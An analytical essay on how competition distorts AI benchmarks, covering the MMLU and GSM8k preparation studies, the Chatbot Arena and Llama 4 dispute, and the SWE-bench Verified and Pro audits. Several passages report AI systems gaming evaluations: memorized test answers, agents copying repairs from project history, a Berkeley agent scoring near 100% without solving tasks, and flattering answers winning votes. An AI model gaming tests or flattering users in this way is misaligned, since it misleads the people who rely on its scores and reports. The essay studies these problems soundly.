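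To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models, which have had their main training on text but no further training as assistants. They compared models from before and after November 2023, when reports of such practices began to appear. For the same amount of computing power used in training, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8k.

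They then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU, and on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8k. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards the two groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that the newer models had been ahead mainly because they had already trained on similar questions.

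One of their experiments separates the effect of practice from that of memorised answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage in the usual format, where the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

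Unlike the drops on ImageNet, this changes the models' ranking. After equal training, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8k, and one moved by 21. On MMLU the average was 4.8 places and the maximum 16. There is evidence of both the developers' behaviour and an effect on rankings, but the researchers could not observe how much practice each model had received.

Whether the effect counts as a loss of accuracy depends on what the buyer wants. Practice at arithmetic word problems makes a model better for a school that needs help with them, but it is benchmark-specific preparation for a company that takes GSM8k as a sign of general reasoning.

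### The same training for everyone

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model this same training as a general remedy. They draw a comparison with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the remedy on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model separately for each benchmark. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better 76% of the time before the equal training and 88% of the time after it. A buyer could then rely more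 on a benchmark that does not quite match the intended use. But this agreement does not establish construct validity, because all 24 benchmarks could be measuring something the buyer does not need.

The remedy requires suitable training material, and the scores depend on which material is chosen. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on four sets of reasoning problems and got scores on a mathematics test that differed by over 16 points. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer, which teaches the model the format. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It answers each question several times, and the training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. The gains do not seem to come from learning the particular questions, because when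 models practised on only half of them, the scores on the other half were almost the same.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to improved versions that other researchers had published. The improved versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average, though some of that gap may come from differences in how the various papers ran the test. After equal practice, the gap almost vanished. But one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model, stayed ahead, so the method does not simply make all models look alike.

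Equal training has practical limits for buyers and regulators. Whoever runs the test must be able to train the models, which a customer of a closed commercial system usually cannot do. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested nothing above 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. The adjusted score is also for a model that nobody is selling. It suits a company that plans to train the model further, but a company that will use the product unmodified should test it in that form. The adjusted score also does little for threshold use, since a regulator has to judge the system that people will use.

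### Rankings with money at stake

None of these benchmarks decided a contract or a licence. Companies competed hard on ImageNet for prestige and its ranking held up, but they had prepared to roughly the same degree. Competition for money might distort rankings more by making preparation less equal, as Frankel and Kartik's model would suggest.

GSM1k offers a hint of this. Zhang and colleagues also tested some little-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that included GSM8k, and many did substantially worse on the new problems. They take this as evidence of Goodhart's law and suspect that the developers were mainly gaming the benchmark. I think the first conclusion is better supported than the second. Models picked from the top of a ranking will include some that scored well by luck, and a lower score on fresh questions doesn't show what the developers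 intended.

The evidence is more mixed for systems released in 2025 and 2026. Wang and Heckel's results show that unequal preparation still distorts comparisons among small models with downloadable weights, including versions from papers published in those years. The reassuring GSM1k results for the strongest models date from April to July 2024, and the test is of little use for judging their successors because the best models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8k by June 2024. At that level, a score on 1,205 questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a one-point lead between two models may be due to chance.

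Close to half of widely used benchmarks also no longer separate the leading models, according to a 2026 study that Koyejo cites. Buyers comparing those models have to use harder tests, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which has had contamination problems too, or rankings by users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena. The stability of the ImageNet ranking is little evidence that rankings on either will be stable, because the competing developers do not share a training set.

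## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: competing for a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by its visitors' votes. Visitors ask whatever they like, so developers cannot memorise the questions, and by 2025 the site had become the best-known ranking of language models. In April 2025, Meta advertised a rating near the top of the list, but the rating belonged to a version of its Llama 4 model that the public could not download. Later that month, researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. There is good evidence of how developers responded to the ranking, but less evidence of how much accuracy the ranking lost as a result.

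### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Researchers from Berkeley and several other universities launched the site in May 2023, and by spring 2025 it had collected over three million votes.

The share of battles (the site's word for these comparisons) that a model wins would be a misleading score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sport. It gives each model *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and assumes that

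probability that a voter prefers *i* to *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(β*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Two models that never meet can still be compared through opponents they share. The Arena publishes the strengths on a more readable scale:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

On this scale, voters should prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51% of the time.

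The rating measures what visitors like, on the questions they choose to ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters and that its users are disproportionately software developers. One set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. A law firm that wants help with long contracts may learn little from such votes, even if no developer has tailored a model to them.

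### The version that Meta did not release

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), highlighted that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena, placing second. Testers soon noticed that the model they could download behaved differently.

The Arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". They then tested the version Meta had released, which came 32nd.

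Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets, but the complaint about the Arena was that Meta had entered a different model from the one it released. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with all kinds of versions. The article adds that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the model's name there included "Experimental".

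In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account. He told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reports that he had had almost no involvement in the company's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving on poor terms with its new AI leadership.

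Meta clearly did some preparation specifically for the benchmark. Whether this was gaming depends on whether Meta meant to mislead people, and LeCun's remark is the most direct evidence that it did. However, Meta's announcement described the version as experimental, though it did not warn that the downloadable model would behave differently. The score of 1417 may well have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but a buyer who took it as a rating of the released model would have been badly misled. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models are often marginal, so the fall of 30 places may exaggerate the gap.

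### The best of several ratings

Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

To find unreleased models, the researchers used a script to collect 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who made it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from a university laboratory. Meta had another 16 on the separate ranking for models that handle images. The counts are approximate because models can misidentify their maker, and Meta's is probably unusually high because the period preceded the launch of Llama 4.

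A developer could see the rating of each private variant, release the one it preferred and leave the other ratings unpublished. Choosing the variant with the highest rating inflates the published rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose two variants both have a true rating of 1200, and chance independently moves each measured rating up or down 6 points with equal probability. The higher of the two measured ratings will be 1206 in three cases out of four and 1194 in the fourth, when both move down. Its average is 1203, which is 3 points above the true rating of either variant.

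In practice the error varies more smoothly. Singh and colleagues show that if the opponents are equally strong, its standard deviation is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The table shows how far the highest rating would exceed the true one on average if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Equally good variants tested | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
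|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

An extra 13 points would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to 52%, but could move it up several places. When the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, one scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. New votes after release gradually remove this kind of luck. If the site adds 3,000 votes to the original 3,000, the average inflation from 27 variants falls from 13 points to about 6.

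The gain is larger if the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues also simulated this case, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary of the results gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanied the Arena's reply, objects that the simulation confuses luck with a real choice between models. The note argues that the effect of luck disappears as votes accumulate, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

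Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are equally useful but differ in how much they flatter the user. If voters like flattery, the most flattering variant will win and will keep its lead as new votes come in. Its rating will accurately reflect what voters like but will be a less accurate measure of usefulness. A developer that can test many variants may also outrank a developer that has slightly better models but enters only one.

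### Unequal access to conversations

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the Arena sends to it, while one whose model runs on a third party's servers could often request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate from the number of battles that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but which often carry usage restrictions, together received 29.7%, and another 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.9%.

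This is partly because the Arena does not show all models equally often. One Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers sampled on a single day, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI exceeded 3.4%. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its official list of retired models contained only 47.

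Retiring models can distort the ranking even if developers do nothing to prepare for the Arena. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that old and new battles test the same thing, but the mix of prompts changes. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model's record is still based on the older mix. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

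Access to recent prompts is useful because some prompts recur. Of the single-question prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To see how much a developer might gain from such data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. The training runs were equally long, but Arena conversations made up 0% of the examples in one, 30% in another and 70% in the third.

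They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. GPT-4o compared each answer with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's and picked the better one. They also ran the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

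The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. The experiment only partly supports this, because a model can become much better at answering open questions without learning more facts for a multiple-choice test. Open-ended questions from people who do not visit the Arena would have been a better comparison. The experiment also shows only what a developer could gain. The researchers think companies probably use Arena data in this way, but they did not observe any company doing so.

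### The Arena's reply

The operators, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The table shows their replies next to the charges.

| Charge | Reply | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few favoured companies test many variants. | The policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and all developers could test several variants if the site had capacity. | Whether smaller developers knew this |
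| Private testing can raise a rating by 100 points. | The effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears with fresh votes. | Whether real differences between variants should count as inflation |
| Identical models received different ratings. | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. | No fact, only whether a developer should be able to pick the higher rating |
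| Open-source models receive under 9% of the data. | Open models account for 40.9%. | Very little, since the reply includes open-weight models and the paper's own figures for both groups add up to 38.6% |
| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112%. | The test was ArenaHard, which has fixed questions and no human voters. | Whether the gain would carry over to the Arena |
| Large companies' models appear more often. | The site shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. | No fact, only whether this is fair |

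The two sides give similar estimates of how many points luck can add. For 50 variants, the operators estimate 11 points, the calculation above gives 14, and an approximate formula in the paper gives 18.

The two sides disagree more about whether every developer had the same opportunity. LMArena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that Cohere had never tested privately before and did so only for their study. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy left this unclear.

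The dispute over ArenaHard is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and the Arena's ranking. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena conversations, because training towards a proxy can weaken its link to what it is meant to measure. Only a trial with human voters would show how much of the gain on ArenaHard carries over to the Arena.

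In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the operators' first response, that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. He found this disappointing because a company can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. He wanted each leading model to carry a note listing the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores.

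### Length, formatting and flattery

Voters look at two answers briefly and may not check the facts. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the comparison, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Many of these disagreements may have been matters of taste, but in one example voters preferred an answer that invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*.

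Readers could examine many more examples in the Llama 4 battles. Under a post on the blog thezvi, one commenter listed steps for winning on the Arena, starting with praising the user. This was an impression from reading the answers, and nobody there measured how many votes the praise gained.

The Arena does have a statistical correction for length and formatting, which it calls style control. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

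probability that a voter prefers *i* to *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(β*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ* − γ*s*))

Here *s* is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer *i*'s answer is, and γ measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. Style control estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes more and wins 57% of the votes. The ordinary method would put that model about 50 points ahead, while style control would remove the lead if it estimated γ correctly.

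Style control moved the experimental Llama 4 from second place to fifth. The operators had said that Meta customised this version to please voters, yet it still ranked far above the released version, which was 32nd. The experimental version may have been better in some ways, or it may have appealed to voters in ways that style control does not measure, such as flattery, which a count of words and headings misses. Style control can also overcorrect, because a longer answer is sometimes longer for a good reason.

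The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025 the Arena switched its ranking of search models back to the ordinary method, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more biases that the company found in May 2026, after it began turning some ordinary chats on the site into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and a model also had an advantage if one from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation. The Arena now estimates both effects and removes them in the same way as style.

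### New rules and a new company

The operators changed several rules after the dispute. In July 2025 they strengthened the filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. In September they started marking a model's rating as "preliminary" if the model had taken part anonymously before its release. The label stays until the site collects enough fresh votes. This rule is broader than the operators' original promise, which applied only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. But the original promise specified 2,000 fresh votes, and the published rule gives no number.

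Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer may get a rating for a model that is openly available only on Arena if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks. The developer must confirm in writing that the rated and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ. Arena also promises to publish a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for.

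But developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they do not want, which is the practice Singh and colleagues criticised most. They had asked the Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. The policy sets no fixed limit, and a private rating may rest on as few as 1,000 votes. The earlier table shows that inflation is larger with so few votes. The Arena still shares conversations with developers to help them improve the models they are testing.

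According to Contrary Research's *LMArena*, the research group LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena as an academic side project, and the site has since become a company. The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, and in its changelog it now explains changes in method to "the community and our customers". Because it serves the developers it ranks, it has a reason to keep them happy, though it also needs the public to trust its ranking. This conflict of interest is a risk, but neither Singh and colleagues nor Willison presents evidence that anyone has paid for a better rating.

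The company also no longer relies on votes alone. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks by signs such as whether users download the resulting files or have to ask again. These signs also need correction. Until September 2026, one score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena now judges every turn it can assess.

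### Whether customers and investors follow the ranking

Developers evidently care about the Arena. Meta made its Arena rating one of the main points of a product launch, and in November 2024 Google and OpenAI took first place from each other three times in eight days. Willison writes that people now use these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, but he gives no example of an investor who did so.

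Evidence from customers points partly the other way. Willison compared the Arena with OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between different companies' models. At the end of April 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on the Arena but first on OpenRouter by text processed over the previous month. These customers were evidently not just choosing the Arena's top-ranked model. But OpenRouter's figures also reflect price, and Willison warns that one very large customer could change the order. Its users may also be better able than most buyers to test models themselves. Measuring the ranking's own effect on sales would require tracking a model's use as its rank changed while its price and abilities stayed the same.

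## SWE-bench Verified: a coding score that its sponsor abandoned

Chatbot Arena scores depend on visitors' taste, but programming benchmarks can run a model's code to check whether it works. The best known is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in real software. In August 2024 OpenAI and the test's creators released an improved version, SWE-bench Verified, and developers began quoting scores on it whenever they launched a model. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to stop too. It had found that some hidden tests rejected correct answers, which lowers scores, and that models had memorized some answers, which raises them.

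### From an issue to a hidden test

Programmers keep much of their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can read the public projects. A user who finds a fault describes it in an issue, and a programmer with a repair submits it as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to the code. The project's maintainers then merge the changes or ask for more work. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turns these records into a test. It contains 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025).

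One task comes from SymPy, a library for doing algebra by computer. A user reported that a function called kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives this report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to fix the bug without seeing the tests that grade its work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of these tests failed on the old code and passed after the human repair. For this task, one of them checks that kernS returns the right expression. Other tests passed both before and after the repair, and they check whether the model has broken something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

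This grading can be unfair because programmers write tests to check their own fix, not every possible one. In an example OpenAI gives from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, so the hidden test requires a warning that it is going away, in the exact words they agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see. A model that makes the setting work fails the task, even though that is a sensible response to the issue.

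### The 500-task version

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. The framework treated the ability to do software engineering unaided as a key part of "Medium" risk in the model autonomy category. Impossible tasks in the benchmark would make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it was.

OpenAI therefore asked 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o, which had scored 16% on the original test, scored 33.2% on the new one. The new version had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

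Verified was a fairer test, but the skill it tested was somewhat narrow. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 repairs would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Deng and colleagues count 161 repairs that change only one or two lines. The research group Epoch AI describes Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

SWE-bench Verified nevertheless became a standard figure in launch announcements. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that regularly cited it. There is much less evidence about whether customers used it to choose models.

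Developers could raise the score without changing the model by improving its scaffold, the software that lets it search files, run code and try again. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. According to *SWE-rebench* (2025), developers often tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, which may fit them to its peculiarities. Scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page improved significantly in February 2026, after Epoch upgraded its scaffold and gave models more room to work, according to the page's changelog.

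Developers can also buy programming tasks for training, such as those that Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises as "Compatible with SWE-bench out of the box". The advertisement is evidence of a market for such tasks, but it doesn't show whether practising on them makes a model better at programming in general.

### OpenAI's audit

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

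| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the issue does not specify | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check features that the issue does not ask for | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests require a function named get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct repair that calls the function something else fails. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three issues. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

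OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which it had picked because a strong model often failed them. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark of 500. There may be more among the 362 tasks it did not audit, particularly tasks whose tests are too lenient, because OpenAI did not review tasks that models usually pass.

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% would then be close to the maximum, which could explain the slowdown by itself. But some models solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One of these tasks comes from the web framework Django, and its tests require a setting called edit_only that the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced this setting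 in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the repair from only a task's identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The example from GPT-5.2 is less convincing because the repair was two lines long and most of it follows from the issue's title, which was in the prompt.

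These examples are good evidence of contamination, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorized. GPT-5 also had access to the correct repair while it questioned the models. OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

### Lower scores and higher scores

Tests that reject correct repairs make a model look worse than it is, while remembered answers make it look better. The unfair tests were part of the benchmark from the start, so they are not a Goodhart effect. Contamination can be one if competition for the score led developers to train on the tasks or take less care to filter them out, but OpenAI's audit contains no evidence about what developers intended. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen these public projects, and this exposure would have happened even without competition for the score.

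If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 nearly impossible tasks from memory, memorization added about 6 percentage points (31 of 500 tasks) to its score. This estimate is rough. The model may have guessed some of the hidden requirements, which would make the effect smaller, but memory may also have helped it with ordinary tasks.

Six points from memorized answers would be enough to change a ranking. Suppose model A solves 85% of the 418 sound tasks and none of the 82 flawed ones, while model B solves 80% of the sound tasks and has memorized the answers to 31 flawed ones. A solves 355 tasks and scores 71%, while B solves 334 + 31 = 365 and scores 73%. B ranks higher even though it is worse at programming. The unfair tests make this worse because skill is not enough to pass them, so memorized answers help most there.

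OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. The evidence supports this for small differences near the top of the ranking. It does not show that memorization explains most of the rise from GPT-4o's 33% to over 70%, and OpenAI itself says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release.

### Would the maintainers accept the repair?

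Maintainers may reject a repair that passes every test. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written repairs, covering 95 tasks, and decide whether they would merge each one. Five models wrote the repairs, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which repairs came from AI.

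The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, without being told that the projects had already merged them, and accepted only 68%. To account for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 points below the models' benchmark scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the repairs that passed the tests.

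Some of the rejected repairs were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem, so the hidden tests had been too lenient as well as too strict. METR also had maintainers review some repairs that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and maintainers would have accepted a failed repair for only one of them. This result may differ from OpenAI's finding of 82 flawed tasks because OpenAI looked for flaws among difficult tasks, and because a repair that a strict test rejects unfairly may have other faults that a maintainer would object to. METR's sample was also small and not random.

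METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests but only 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

Most of the gap is probably not a Goodhart effect, because the tests were never designed to check whether code is tidy or easy to maintain. If models had improved more at passing the tests than at useful programming, the gap should have widened over time. METR estimates that the adjusted acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this difference is not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

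A rejected repair can still save work. In an earlier study of 18 tasks from two other projects, METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the model's repairs and judged that none was ready to merge. But they estimated that the four repairs that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

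METR's later study gave the models only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the code quality problems.

### The move to SWE-bench Pro

After abandoning Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects and require much larger repairs, averaging 107 lines of code across four files. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by taking the public tasks only from projects with "copyleft" licences and by buying private code from start-ups. Copyleft licences generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, and they expected this to discourage companies from training commercial models on the public projects.

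| Set | Tasks | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | Anyone can see the tasks |
| Commercial | 276 | Private code, with published scores |
| Held-out | 858 | Private, for checking later whether models have overfitted to the public set |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were nearly level on the public set, at 42.7% and 41.8%, but scored 9.1% and 15.7% on the commercial set. The drop does not prove contamination, since the start-ups' code may be harder to work with. The held-out set would be a better check for contamination because it resembles the public one. But a company choosing between the two models for its own private code could have learned little from the public scores.

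The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI's check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete Pro solution from memory.

OpenAI recommended Pro for less than five months. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI carried out another audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision and classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the set. Human engineers reviewed the same tasks and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken. It withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI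 benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

Many of the faults had also appeared in Verified. In one task, the instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two. Other tests were too lenient and passed incomplete repairs. If the broken tasks had all been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so the broken tasks it passed made up at least a tenth of all the tasks. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes, and others may have come from lucky guesses, memory or copying.

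According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 after finding that some models copied the correct repair from the project's recorded history instead of working it out. Copying raises a model's score even if the model has never seen the task before, so removing test answers from the training data would not prevent it. The copying is not evidence that the developers intended to cheat.

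Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test made by Datacurve. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks written from scratch, which agents attempt without internet access. After the switch, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. The two tests contain different kinds of tasks, so the end of copying may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

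OpenAI had an interest in discrediting Pro, because GPT-5.5 scored only 31 on it, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Datacurve also had an interest, since it was promoting a rival benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports Datacurve's check of 30 Pro tasks, in which the tests rejected 24% of the repairs that an AI judge considered correct and accepted 8.5% of those it considered wrong. But *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who independently audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The exact figure is uncertain, but all three checks found that the grading was seriously unreliable.

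Other benchmarks have the same problem. In April 2026 a team at Berkeley demonstrated an agent that exploited weaknesses in eight benchmarks for AI agents. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving a single task. A high score on these tests therefore does not require any ability at the tasks, but this is not evidence that any developer obtained its published scores this way.

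### Real ability behind the scores

These results also don't show that AI models cannot program. *Are LLMs not getting better*, another LessWrong post, concludes from METR's acceptance rates that the models' programming had not improved for over a year, because a flat line fits the data slightly better than a rising one. But there are only five models, and METR warns that its data are weak evidence about the trend. A flat acceptance rate can also hide progress. The rate barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many repairs that would once have failed the tests now had only style problems.

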